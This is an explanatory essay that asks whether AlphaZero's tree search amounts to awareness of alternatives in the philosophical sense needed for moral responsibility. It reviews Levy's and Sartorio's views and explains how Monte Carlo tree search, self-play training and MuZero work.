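# Whether tree search in game-playing programs such as AlphaZero counts as weighing alternatives

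## What awareness of alternatives is, and whether responsibility requires it

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Before each move, it examines thousands of possible continuations, which are sequences of its own moves and the opponent's replies. Programmers call this tree search because the program stores the continuations as a branching structure. AlphaZero is an explicit planner, a program that generates possible actions, predicts where they lead and scores the results before acting.

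A person who did all this before acting would count as having weighed her alternatives. Many philosophers think this matters for blame, because they hold that a person deserves blame for an action only if she was aware that she could have acted otherwise. A program that searches might have that awareness, lack it, or have only a functional analogue of it, which is a process that does the same job in producing behaviour, whether or not it is the same capacity. Deciding among these possibilities requires a fairly exact account of the awareness, and some reason to believe that blame depends on it, which not every philosopher accepts.

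In the sense that concerns these philosophers, an agent is morally responsible for an action if she is open to praise or blame for it. They usually recognise two conditions for responsibility, a control (or freedom) condition on the agent's power over what she did and an epistemic condition on what she knew or was aware of when she did it. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that the two are usually taken to be jointly sufficient, so that an agent who meets both is responsible. Control has received most of the attention. One standard notion of control, according to the Encyclopedia's entry *Moral Responsibility*, requires that the agent be able to do otherwise than she does. Philosophers long thought the epistemic condition was the easy one, and they have come to see how difficult it is only in the last twenty years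 or so.

The entry on the epistemic condition gives an example in which John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John had no good reason to press the button. Assuming he had whatever control responsibility requires, what did he have to be aware of to deserve blame?

To be responsible for pressing the button, John had to be aware of his action under a description that fits it. If he took the button for a light switch, or did not know that Mary was on the treadmill, he seems to have an excuse, unless his ignorance was his own fault. He also had to be aware of the action's moral significance. Some philosophers think he must have believed that pressing the button was wrong (awareness *de dicto*), while others require only a belief about whatever made it wrong, such as that it would hurt Mary (awareness *de re*).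 He had to be aware of the consequences too, but philosophers disagree about how much detail he must have foreseen. Some think he must have foreseen a broken arm, others that foreseeing harm to somebody is enough. Finally, he had to believe that he could do something else that was permissible, such as leaving the button alone.

### Levy's requirement

The Encyclopedia cites the philosopher Neil Levy's *Hard Luck* (2011) for the requirement about alternatives. Levy writes that agents may not need "genuine access to alternative possibilities" when they choose, but they do need "epistemic access to a range of alternatives". In his view, they deserve blame only if they believed "that alternatives were available to them" and grasped "the significance of these alternatives".

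Awareness of alternatives consists of a belief that other courses of action are available and an understanding of what is at stake in them. Both concern how the agent sees her situation, and she may be wrong. For example, a night porter breaks down an antique door to get out of a flooding cellar. A second door behind him is unlocked, but he blamelessly believes that it is locked. Blame seems unfair, even though he had a harmless way out. If instead the second door is jammed, but he believes that it opens and smashes the antique one out of spite, blame seems fair even though he had no harmless way out. In both cases, whether blame seems fair depends on what he believed about the doors.

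One of Levy's own cases shows why belief in alternatives needs the second part. Montminy (2021) retells it in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*. A grandfather gives his granddaughter Betty peanut butter for lunch, and she has an allergic reaction and goes to the emergency room. Nobody had told him about the allergy, and he had no reason to suspect it. Presumably he believed that he could serve something else, a permissible alternative, but he had no idea that it mattered.

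Levy takes the case to show that the epistemic condition is "built right into" the control condition. On his view, Grandfather is blameless because he did not know about the allergy and so had no control over the reaction. Montminy replies that Grandfather freely and knowingly serves the peanut butter, and that his excuse is not knowing that serving it is wrong in the circumstances. The Encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* report that the orthodox view separates the two conditions, as Montminy does, while a few philosophers deny that there is a distinctive epistemic condition.

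Montminy seems right about Grandfather. Drawing on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account, he also lists the epistemic conditions an agent must meet just to act freely. She must be able to recognise sufficient reasons to do otherwise in a reasonable share of nearby situations, take there to be some reason for what she is doing, and know that she is doing it. He does not include a belief that another course is open to her right now. If blame requires that belief, the requirement must come from something other than this account of freedom. On Levy's view, by contrast, an agent without the belief also lacks the relevant kind of control.

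Levy writes of "a range" of alternatives that the agent must believe in, but the Encyclopedia requires at least one, provided that it is permissible. There is a good reason to prefer the Encyclopedia's version. Miller's handbook chapter, *The Epistemic Condition*, sets out the principle, which many writers in the field rely on, that an agent is blameworthy for something only if it was reasonable to expect her to avoid it. She needs to know only one way of avoiding it for that expectation to be reasonable. If John knows that he can leave the button alone, knowing that he could also ask Mary to step off first adds nothing to what others may expect of him.

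Extra options that are all wrong add nothing either. Suppose John believes that he must press one of six buttons and that each will injure somebody equally badly. He is aware of five alternatives but of no way to avoid injuring somebody. In his review of *Hard Luck*, Bailey quotes a similar remark by Levy, that direct responsibility is responsibility for "a choice between options of conflicting moral valence". Six equally harmful buttons present no such conflict. By this standard the number of options would not matter, even in a program whose search runs to thousands of positions.

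The principle of reasonable expectation has a rival in the quality-of-will view, on which people are blameworthy exactly when their conduct shows a lack of concern for others. Miller illustrates the two with Tamias, a bookkeeper whose employer is secretly trafficking people. If the accounts never give him a hint of this, he is blameless. If he notices suspicious entries and pushes the thought away, he is plausibly to blame, though he still does not know the truth. A defender of reasonable expectation explains the difference by what others could expect Tamias to find out, and a quality-of-will theorist by how much he cared.

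The two approaches agree about the bookkeeper but differ over alternatives. Suppose someone blamelessly believes that she has no way out of doing a terrible thing, but would have done it gladly anyway. It is hard to see how anyone could reasonably expect her to take a way out that she does not believe exists, yet she clearly shows ill will.

### Sartorio's objection

Sartorio (2016), in *Ignorance, alternative possibilities, and the epistemic conditions for responsibility*, argues that an agent of roughly this kind can be blameworthy. Her argument builds on a thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969 against the principle of alternative possibilities. *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* (2009) states this principle as the claim that nobody is morally responsible for an action unless he could have acted differently.

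In Frankfurt's story, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black would rather not reveal his intentions, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, ready to intervene only if Jones is going to decide on something else. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones seems responsible for the action even though he could not have done otherwise.

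This does not refute Levy's requirement, which is only that the agent believe he could do otherwise. Jones believes this because he has never heard of Black. Sartorio therefore changes what the agent believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sartorio concludes that an agent can be blameworthy even if she believes, or knows, that she could not have done otherwise, as long as this belief does not interfere with her own deliberation about whether to perform the wrong action. Applied to Frankfurt's characters, Sartorio's reasoning is roughly as follows.

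1. In the original story Jones is blameworthy, although Black's presence leaves him no alternative.
2. He is blameworthy because Black plays no part in what happens. Jones acts for his own reasons, just as he would have done if Black had stayed at home.
3. Now suppose that somebody tells Jones about Black, so that he believes, correctly, that he cannot do otherwise.
4. The belief makes no difference to him. He does not reason that he may as well give in. He considers the action, likes it for the same bad reasons as before, and does it.
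5. His belief about Black is then as idle as Black. If an idle intervener does not excuse him, an idle belief about the intervener does not excuse him either.
6. So an agent can deserve blame without believing that any alternative was open to her.

The argument depends mostly on step 5, which fits Sartorio's wider view of freedom. Sartorio (2018) holds that "the causal or actually explanatory facts play the more direct grounding role", so whether someone acted freely depends primarily on what actually produced the action. Her view does not need to settle whether an ability to do otherwise underlies those facts.

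Defenders of the requirement can challenge the argument at several points. *Alternatives and responsibility* would reject step 1. The chapter argues that blame requires alternatives but praise does not, because the primary question is whether the agent *should* have done otherwise.

Step 4 is open to doubt too. According to *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, people who deliberate take their options to be "open alternatives we might decide on". If deliberation always involves this, then a Jones who is certain that only one decision is possible is no longer deliberating about it, and his belief has interfered after all. Sartorio's defender might say that Jones can still lean one way or the other before Black acts. But then Jones does believe he has an alternative, though a thin one. He can do the thing on his own account, or he can start to refuse and have Black force it on him, which would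 at least not be his wrongdoing. It is unclear whether so thin an alternative would satisfy Levy, but the objection is strong enough that nobody should treat his requirement as settled.

If Sartorio is right, an agent can be blameworthy without believing that she has an alternative. Her failure to represent alternatives would then not show that she is blameless, and facts about what moved her would be more informative. The belief that one has no choice would still excuse when it explains the action, as when a bank clerk hands over the money because she thinks that the gunman has left her no other option. The requirements about action, moral significance and consequences would also remain. Sartorio keeps a requirement of awareness too, since on her view it can be enough for blame that the agent is aware of acting from morally reproachable reasons, whether or not she also thinks the action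 wrong overall.

### Whether the belief must be conscious

Levy requires belief, which is a weaker condition than knowledge. A case from the philosopher Gideon Rosen shows why belief may be enough. Dorfman buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, and puts it in his wife's tea. It really is arsenic, but Dorfman doesn't know that, because he had no good reason to trust the chemist, and nobody would blame him less for lacking that knowledge.

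A harder question is whether the agent must have the belief in mind at the time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, defines occurrent beliefs as those the agent consciously thinks, considers or feels. Dispositional beliefs are not occurrent but are disposed to become so under certain conditions. For example, most people have a dispositional belief about the name of the street where they grew up, which becomes occurrent when somebody asks.

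Michael Zimmerman argues that an agent is culpable only if her belief about wrongdoing is occurrent, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in full. He reasons that if a belief is not occurrent, the agent cannot intend either to heed it or not to heed it. Without such an intention, she cannot act deliberately on the belief or deliberately despite it, so the belief plays no role in the reason for which she acts. Culpability, he holds, requires her belief about wrongdoing to play such a role. Levy argued similarly in 2009 that others can reasonably expect of people only what they can do by explicit reasoning, and that nobody can deliberately guide her reasoning by considerations of which she is unaware.

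Opponents dispute the third step in Zimmerman's argument. Suppose somebody decides to go to the park because she consciously thinks that she needs a break. She also believes, without thinking of it just then, that the park is pleasant and that her friends often go there, and these background beliefs can be among her reasons. Similarly, John may think only about not getting caught while he plans his attack on Mary, and go ahead despite a standing belief that the attack is wrong. In Ishtiyaque Haji's example, Tara drinks her third gin and tonic without consciously thinking that getting drunk is wrong, though she believes it is, and she may still be blameworthy. There is also a practical worry that if only conscious belief counted, people could escape blame by taking care not to think about what they were doing.

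These arguments mostly concern the belief that an action is wrong, but they support the dispositional side even more clearly when applied to alternatives. Hardly anyone who does wrong consciously thinks that she could refrain. John, with his finger on the button, probably does not think "I could leave this alone", but if asked, he would say that of course he could. It seems absurd to excuse him because the thought never crossed his mind.

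Zimmerman and Levy accept results of this kind, at least in their stricter writings. If only conscious awareness of wrongdoing makes an agent directly blameworthy, a person who acts in ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance goes back to an earlier act that she consciously took to be wrong, and such acts are probably rare. According to Bailey, Levy holds that the epistemic conditions "are so demanding that they are rarely satisfied" and concludes, with some further argument, that nobody is ever blameworthy for anything. Bailey suspects that the standards are too high. Either way, people would often fail the strict version of the test too, so we would learn little about how a program differs from people if it failed. By 2014 Levy had adopted a dispositional view, with an account of when information is available to an agent.

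The looser standard is still tied to consciousness. The Internet Encyclopedia defines a dispositional belief as one that can become occurrent, and an occurrent belief as a conscious one. A stored record that could never come to anybody's mind is not a dispositional belief in this sense, however reliably it guides behaviour. Someone could drop the requirement that the belief can become conscious, and count any stored information that steers action in the right way. A machine could then meet the standard without being conscious, but that person would need to argue that having such information still counts as awareness.

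### Questions for a planner

Levy's requirement combines several conditions that usually occur together in a healthy adult but may not in a program. Considering them separately, with Sartorio's objection in mind, raises five questions about any explicit planner.

1. **Does it represent options, and which ones?** The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020), in its article on the ethics of ignorance, separates people who never considered a matter from people who considered it and got it wrong, and it lists "that they could act otherwise" among the things of which an agent may be ignorant. A planner might likewise never generate an action, or generate it and misjudge it. Some philosophers hold people responsible even for what they failed to consider.

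2. **Do the options affect the choice?** A program could list alternatives and then act exactly as it would have done without the list. Sartorio's objection gives this question its importance, since on her view a belief that does no work in producing the action neither excuses nor condemns.

3. **Does it grasp their significance?** Grandfather knew that he could serve something else. A planner attaches scores to its options, and it remains to find out what the scores are about, and whether they have anything to do with what makes an action permissible or wrong.

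4. **Does it represent them as its own?** Levy's wording is that alternatives were available *to them*. John could believe that the man at the wall is free to step back, having seen him in a mirror, without realising that he is that man. He would lack a first-person representation, which represents something as concerning oneself and not merely as concerning an entity that happens to be oneself.

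5. **Can it use the information?** John can answer a question about what else he might have done, feel regret over it, or act differently next time. His belief that he could have left the button alone is there for all of these purposes. A planner's record of the moves it examined might serve the choice of a single move and nothing else.

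## How AlphaZero chooses a move

Programs that use "search" work quite differently from one another, and the answers to these five questions depend on those differences. For example, AlphaZero does not always play the move with the best average score, and the search tree in MuZero, a later program, may contain illegal moves.

### Game trees and minimax

A game tree is a diagram of the ways a game can go, with the current position as its root. Each legal move is a branch from the root to the position it would produce, and each reply is a further branch from that position. Chess, shogi and Go suit this kind of diagram because both players see the whole board and chance plays no part.

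A complete game tree would show the best move in every position, but the tree for chess is too large to build. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, there are about 900 ways for each player to move once and 810,000 ways for each to move twice. A program therefore builds only part of the tree. It needs a rule for which branches to extend, a way to score the positions where the branches stop, and a way to use those scores to choose a move in the current position.

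Minimax was the standard method for about half a century. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), Alan Turing proposed it in a 1952 paper, along with dividing a game-playing program into a part that searches and a part that evaluates. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same design.

Minimax scores each move on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose that scores run from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), and that the program has two moves. The opponent has three replies to each. After the first move, they are worth 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5 to the program, and after the second, they are worth 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The first move has the higher average (0.4 against 0.1), but a competent opponent will answer with the reply worth −0.5. Minimax therefore gives the first move −0.5 and the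 second move 0, so the program chooses the second. In a deeper tree, the program works from the bottom up, taking the lowest score wherever the opponent is to move and the highest wherever the program is to move.

A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves much of this work without changing the final choice. Once the program has calculated that the second move guarantees 0, it can drop the first move as soon as it finds the reply worth −0.5. The other replies cannot make the first move any better than −0.5, so the program doesn't need to examine them.

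*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero and compared it with programs of this type. Its opponent in chess was Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer chess championship. That version of Stockfish scored a position by adding up features that people had designed, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a weight. Such a score is reliable only when no captures or checks are pending, so a special search played those out first. Other rules made the program search promising lines more deeply than unpromising ones. Deep Blue had a very similar structure, though the details differed considerably.

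Plaat's generation of researchers started out with minimax and learned that a program must try every move, because a harmless-looking move may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which appeared in 2006, deliberately leaves some moves out, but Plaat recalls that it worked much better than minimax in Go.

Monte Carlo tree search is named after the Monte Carlo casino. Early versions scored a new position by playing games from there to the end, with moves chosen largely at random, and counting the wins. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined these playouts with neural networks. AlphaZero has no playouts and scores unfinished games with a neural network alone, but its search is still called Monte Carlo tree search.

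### One simulation

AlphaZero builds its tree by running simulations, each of which normally adds one position. The procedure comes from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go, and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes it in detail. For every move in the tree, the program stores the prior (the probability the network gave the move before any search), the visit count, and the sum and mean of the values returned by simulations that included the move.

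A simulation starts at the root with a stage called selection. The program computes a total for each legal move from the stored numbers, follows the move with the highest total, and repeats this at each new position until it reaches one that it has not yet evaluated. It chooses the opponent's moves in the same way, but rates them from the opponent's point of view, so each side makes moves that look good for that side.

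The second stage is expansion, in which the program adds the new position to the tree with a branch for each legal move. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game, which its programmers supplied, to work out what the board looks like after each move, which moves are legal there and whether the game is over.

The program then evaluates the position by running the neural network once. The network's input is the layout of the pieces, some recent history and a few facts such as whether castling is still legal. The network has two outputs. One is a set of probabilities for the possible moves, which become the priors on the new branches. The chess network gives a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, nearly all of them illegal in any given position. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The other output is the value, a single number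 that estimates how the game will end. If the game has already ended, the program uses the actual result instead.

Finally, in a stage called backup, the program carries the value back up to the root. For each move along the path, it adds one to the visit count, adds the value to the sum and recalculates the mean. It reverses the sign at each level, since a position worth 0.4 to one player is worth −0.4 to the other. The next simulation starts from the root, using the updated counts and means.

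None of these stages includes a minimax calculation. A move's mean includes the results of poor replies as well as good ones, and in the example with two moves, a plain average favoured the wrong move. AlphaZero's average, however, gives more weight to replies that are simulated more often. When it is the opponent's turn in the tree, the selection stage favours the reply that leads to −0.5, so more and more simulations go through that reply. If 90 out of 100 simulations go through it and the other two replies get five each, the first move's mean is −0.365, well below anything the second move can lead to.

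Brunskill (2026) notes in *Lecture 14* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning that AlphaZero's search tree mimics a minimax tree. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that this kind of search converges on the minimax value in games like chess as the number of simulations grows.

Averaging may also suit neural networks, which sometimes give a position a badly wrong value. Minimax selects the highest or lowest score at each step, so it passes the largest errors up to the root. Averaging over many positions tends to cancel the errors out. Silver and colleagues suggest this may explain why AlphaZero could combine a neural network with search so effectively, when earlier chess programs that used neural networks with alpha-beta search could not compete with the best handcrafted programs.

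### The selection rule

At each position, the program follows the move with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's mean value, P is its prior, n is the number of visits to that move, N is the total number of visits to all moves at the position, and c is a constant.

Q is high for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network favoured in advance and that the search has not visited much. Each visit to a move increases n and shrinks that move's bonus. Visits to other moves increase N, so the bonus slowly grows for a move that is not being visited. Early in the search, the simulations mostly follow the priors, and they depend more on Q as visits accumulate.

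The constant c sets how much weight the bonus has. In the version that Schrittwieser and colleagues give, which has the same settings for board games as AlphaZero, c actually rises very slowly with the number of visits, from 1.25 to about 1.29 after 800 visits.

Formulas of this kind were first designed for a problem in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. She has to try each machine often enough to learn which is best, but every coin she puts into a poor machine is wasted.

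Brunskill asks her students why it is slightly strange to apply this rule to a tree search. The rule was designed to limit the losses from bad choices made along the way. The gambler loses real money while she experiments, but a program that simulates a terrible move loses only a little computing time, since only the move it plays on the real board affects the game. The rule is still useful in a tree search because it directs simulations towards moves that lead to good results.

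Suppose, for example, that c is 1.5 and a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The search has visited them ten times in all, so √N is about 3.16. The total for C is 0.40 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 3.16 / 2 = 0.637. This is the highest of the three, so the next simulation goes through C. Suppose it returns a value of 0.30. The table shows the numbers before and after that simulation.

| Move | Prior | Visits before | Mean before | Total before | Visits after | Mean after | Total after |
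|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.507 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.526 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.406 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.423 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.637 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.516 |

C's mean has fallen to 0.35, halfway between 0.40 and 0.30, and its bonus has shrunk because it now has two visits. The totals for A and B have risen because N has gone from 10 to 11, even though the search has produced no new information about either move. A now has the highest total, so the next simulation goes through A.

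If the search stopped there, A would have 7 of the 12 visits, B 3 and C 2. The program would play A, although C has a much higher mean. Even if the last simulation had found a win for A, worth the maximum of +1, A's mean would have risen only to about 0.23.

Twelve simulations are very few. If the means stayed at 0.10, 0.05 and 0.35, A and C would have roughly twenty visits each after about fifty in all, and C would then pull ahead. The search would have overturned the network's initial preference, but only because it ran long enough.

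### Why the visit count decides

The program chooses by visit count rather than by mean because a high mean can come from very few evaluations. C's mean of 0.35 comes from only two, and if the network was badly wrong about one of them, C could be a blunder. A move with a low prior collects many visits only if its mean stays good as the search looks more closely at the replies, so a high visit count is harder to get by luck than a high mean.

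A move with a high prior can collect visits with a lower score than other moves would need, as A did in the example. The visit count therefore reflects both the search results and the network's prior, and the selection rule does not separate the two. The scores guide the search, but AlphaZero chooses its move from the visit counts, so describing it as scoring its options and taking the best is incomplete.

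In matches, AlphaZero plays the most-visited move. During training, it picks each move at random, with probability proportional to the move's visits, so that its games vary. The description of AlphaGo Zero gives one formula for both cases, in which the probability of playing a move is proportional to n^(1/τ), where n is the move's visit count and τ is a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program in the example would play A, B and C with probabilities of 58, 25 and 17 per cent. At 0.5, the probabilities would be 79, 15 and 6 per cent, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of playing A approaches 100 per cent. Silver and colleagues set the temperature to 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game and close to zero after that.

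After AlphaGo Zero plays a move, it keeps the part of the tree below that move as the start of its next search and discards the rest. It resigns instead of moving if the value at the root and the value of the best move both fall below a threshold.

### Self-play training

The procedure depends on the network's priors and values, which are useless at the start of training because the network begins with random settings. The network improves because the program plays a very large number of games against itself, with the search choosing the moves for both sides.

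For each position in these games, the program records how the search divided its visits among the moves and, once the game is over, who won. It then adjusts the network in two ways. It brings the value for that position closer to the actual result, and it brings the priors closer to the shares of visits. Silver and colleagues write the quantity to be minimised as

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's value v with the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second compares the network's probabilities p with the visit shares π and adds up the results over all the moves. The third discourages very large network settings θ, and the constant k controls how strongly.

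In the worked example, C started with a prior of 10 per cent and ended with 17 per cent of the visits. Training on that position would raise C's prior slightly, so the next search of a similar position would try C earlier and more often. Over millions of positions, the network learns much of what the searches have found, and its improved priors and values make later searches better. Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" because the search probabilities usually pick much stronger moves than the network does on its own.

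The search could miss a good move if the move's prior were too low for it ever to be tried. To prevent this, the program adds random noise to the priors at the root during training. In AlphaGo Zero, the noise made up a quarter of each prior, enough that any legal move might be tried, though the search could still reject bad ones.

AlphaGo Zero also tested each new version of its network in 400 games against the best version so far, to guard against getting worse. The new version took over producing training games only if it won more than 55 per cent of the test games. AlphaZero has no such test and continually updates a single network.

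The chess version played 44 million games against itself and was adjusted 700,000 times, each time on 4,096 positions. Training took nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games, and the program overtook Stockfish after about four hours. It learned only from the rules of chess and the results of its own games, without seeing any human games, so nothing in its training corresponds to being told that some moves are permissible and others wrong.

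### How much AlphaZero searches

In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, which took 40 milliseconds in chess, 80 in shogi and 200 in Go. AlphaGo Zero had run 1,600, in about 0.4 seconds.

AlphaZero can search far more during a match. In the 2017 chess match, each program had one minute per move, and AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second. At that speed it could examine nearly five million positions per move, while Stockfish could examine more than four billion. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports somewhat different speeds, from matches with longer time limits and different hardware. Elmo, in the table, was the champion shogi program.

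| Program | Positions per second, 2017 | Positions per second, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Stockfish (chess) | 70 million | 60 million |
| AlphaZero (shogi) | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Elmo (shogi) | 35 million | 25 million |

AlphaZero won both chess matches against Stockfish. In 2017 it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. In 2018, with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds for each move, it won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat Stockfish when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined.

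The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, each on the kind it was designed for, so these comparisons do not show how they would do with equal computing power. They do show that a program can play better than its opponent while examining a tiny fraction as many positions, if it chooses them well. Silver and colleagues call this "arguably a more humanlike approach", which is fair as a remark about selectivity, since human players also look at few positions. But this similarity does not show whether looking at a position involves anything similar in the program and in a person.

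Silver and colleagues also published snapshots of the search tree for a single move, AlphaZero's 30th as White in the first game of their sample against Stockfish. The snapshots were taken after 100 simulations, then 1,000, and so on up to a million, which would take about 17 seconds at 60,000 positions per second. Some simulations explored pushing a pawn to c6, but the program eventually pushed a pawn to d5. People probably have this kind of case in mind when they say that the program weighed two moves and decided between them. In the algorithm, both moves had entries in the same table, and d5 ended up with more visits.

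### MuZero and searching without the rules

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, searches much as AlphaZero does, but it replaces AlphaZero's built-in game rules with a neural network that it trains by playing. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games.

Schrittwieser and colleagues divide MuZero's network into three parts. The first turns the current board, or the recent screen images of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, produces the next hidden state, and predicts any points scored on the way. The third takes a hidden state and produces priors and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position. To look five moves ahead, the program applies the second part five times in a row, without producing a picture of a board.

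The training requires only that the hidden states produce accurate priors, values and scores, not that they resemble real positions. To check these predictions, the program takes a stretch of a game it has played, feeds the first position and the next five actions into the network, and compares each prediction with what happened in the game and with what the search recommended at that point. A hidden state can therefore leave out any feature of the board that does not affect these predictions.

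At the root, MuZero still gets a list of legal moves from the game itself and gives illegal moves a prior of zero. It doesn't check legality deeper in the tree, so a branch there could represent an illegal move, such as moving a piece that the opponent has already captured. This matters little in practice, because the network quickly learns to give very low probabilities to moves that never occur in the games it trains on. The search can also continue past checkmate, but the network learns to keep predicting the same result, so the extra moves do no harm.

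MuZero matched AlphaZero's performance in chess and shogi, and in Go it did slightly better with a smaller network. Its learned model also worked in much longer searches than those used in training. With 10 seconds per move in Go, instead of the roughly 0.1 seconds it had in training, MuZero still matched AlphaZero, which had the true rules. Extra search helped much less in the Atari games, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model is less accurate in those games.

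The result makes it harder to simply equate branches with alternatives. At the root, each branch the program searches is a move it could actually make, because AlphaZero has the rules built in and MuZero has the check. Only these moves could be the alternatives in Levy's requirement, since they are what the program could do now. The branches further down are predictions about where those moves lead. AlphaZero's predictions are always correct about what the rules allow, but they may be quite wrong about how the opponent will play. MuZero plays just as well, even though its predictions can be wrong about the rules too.

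### Tree search in 2025 and 2026

AlphaZero's method is still a standard part of the field. Brunskill taught it at Stanford in the winter of 2026, and her slides list two uses outside games. DeepMind's AlphaTensor found faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), and AlphaDev found faster ways to sort lists. Each turned its task into a kind of one-player game. In AlphaDev, a move adds one instruction to a computer program, and the score depends on whether the finished program works and how fast it runs. Brunskill says the approach can help with any problem that can be expressed as an extremely large search.

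The same idea extends to language models, the networks behind chatbots. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, much as AlphaZero's network gives a prior to each move. A program can therefore treat an unfinished answer as a position and a possible next step as a move. It must also estimate how likely each unfinished answer is to turn out right. This is often the difficult part, because written answers usually have no clear test of success like checkmate in chess.

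Mathematical proof is an exception, since a computer can check each step. DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in November 2025, uses a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's. A language model proposes the next steps of a proof, and the proof-checking program Lean verifies them.

Tree search has proved harder to apply to ordinary text. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had tried Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) while developing its reasoning model R1 but had not got it to work well. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess position, and the company could not train a network to score unfinished answers reliably enough. R1 instead writes out a long line of reasoning before it answers, in which it sometimes abandons one approach and tries another. It may mention several alternatives, but unlike AlphaZero, it has no visit counts for choosing among them.

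## Which moves the search considers

The rules built into AlphaZero give it a complete list of legal moves, so it never overlooks one, as beginners at chess often do. Its programmers also fixed what can count as a move. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the chess network represents a move as one of 64 squares from which to pick up a piece and one of 73 ways to move it. Of these 73, 56 are straight or diagonal moves of one to seven squares, eight are knight's moves, and nine promote a pawn to a piece other than a queen. No combination of square and movement represents offering a draw, which a human player can also do.

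The search gives every legal move in the current position its own branch. Earlier Go programs left out moves that fill in a player's own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, because such moves are nearly always bad, but AlphaGo Zero included even those. Many of these branches are never visited, because a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and the search uses most of its simulations on a few.

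### How a low prior hides a good move

AlphaGo Zero starts the mean of an untried move at zero, the value of an even game, because there are no results to average. The move's total under the selection rule is then just the bonus, c · P · √N.

Suppose the best move found so far has a mean of 0.10 and a better move has a prior of 1 in 1,000. With c at 1.25, the better move's bonus after 800 simulations is 1.25 × 0.001 × √800, or about 0.035. This is less than the other move's mean alone, so the search will not try the better move. The bonus takes at least 6,400 simulations to reach 0.10, or at least 640,000 if the prior is 1 in 10,000. Letting c grow during the search, as MuZero does, reduces the second number to roughly 100,000. AlphaZero ran only 800 simulations per move in training, so it would have chosen its move long before the search tried the better one.

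If the search never visited a good move during training, the network might never learn that the move was good, since it learns nothing from unvisited moves. Adding noise to the priors at the root counters this by leading the search to try moves it would otherwise skip. A quarter of each move's prior is a random share, and these shares add up to 1 across all the moves.

The program randomly gives a few moves large shares of the noise and most moves almost none. If a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 gets a tenth of the noise, its prior rises to about 2.5 per cent, and the search in the example would try it within the first hundred simulations. If the move then does well, the search visits it more often, and training raises its prior. AlphaZero adjusts the noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game, so the noise favours a handful of moves in both chess and Go.

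Noise of this kind seems to have been enough for AlphaZero to discover the twelve most popular human chess openings, each of which it played frequently at some stage of training. But the noise is random, so it is as likely to promote a bad move as a good one. It is also added only at the current position, so moves deeper in the tree keep their ordinary priors. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (2022) points out that a search with this noise is not guaranteed to improve on the network's own choices, which matters most when there are few simulations. It proposes searching a sample of different moves instead.

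### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

Lee Sedol won the fourth game of his March 2016 match against AlphaGo, and the turning point was his move 78. In its account of the match, Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of anyone playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

AlphaGo may have failed to anticipate the move partly because it gave it a tiny prior and hardly searched it, but the figure doesn't establish this. It estimates how likely the move was to be played, not how good AlphaGo's search would have found it. Google gives the same odds for a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, which AlphaGo chose, so the search can select a move that people would almost never play.

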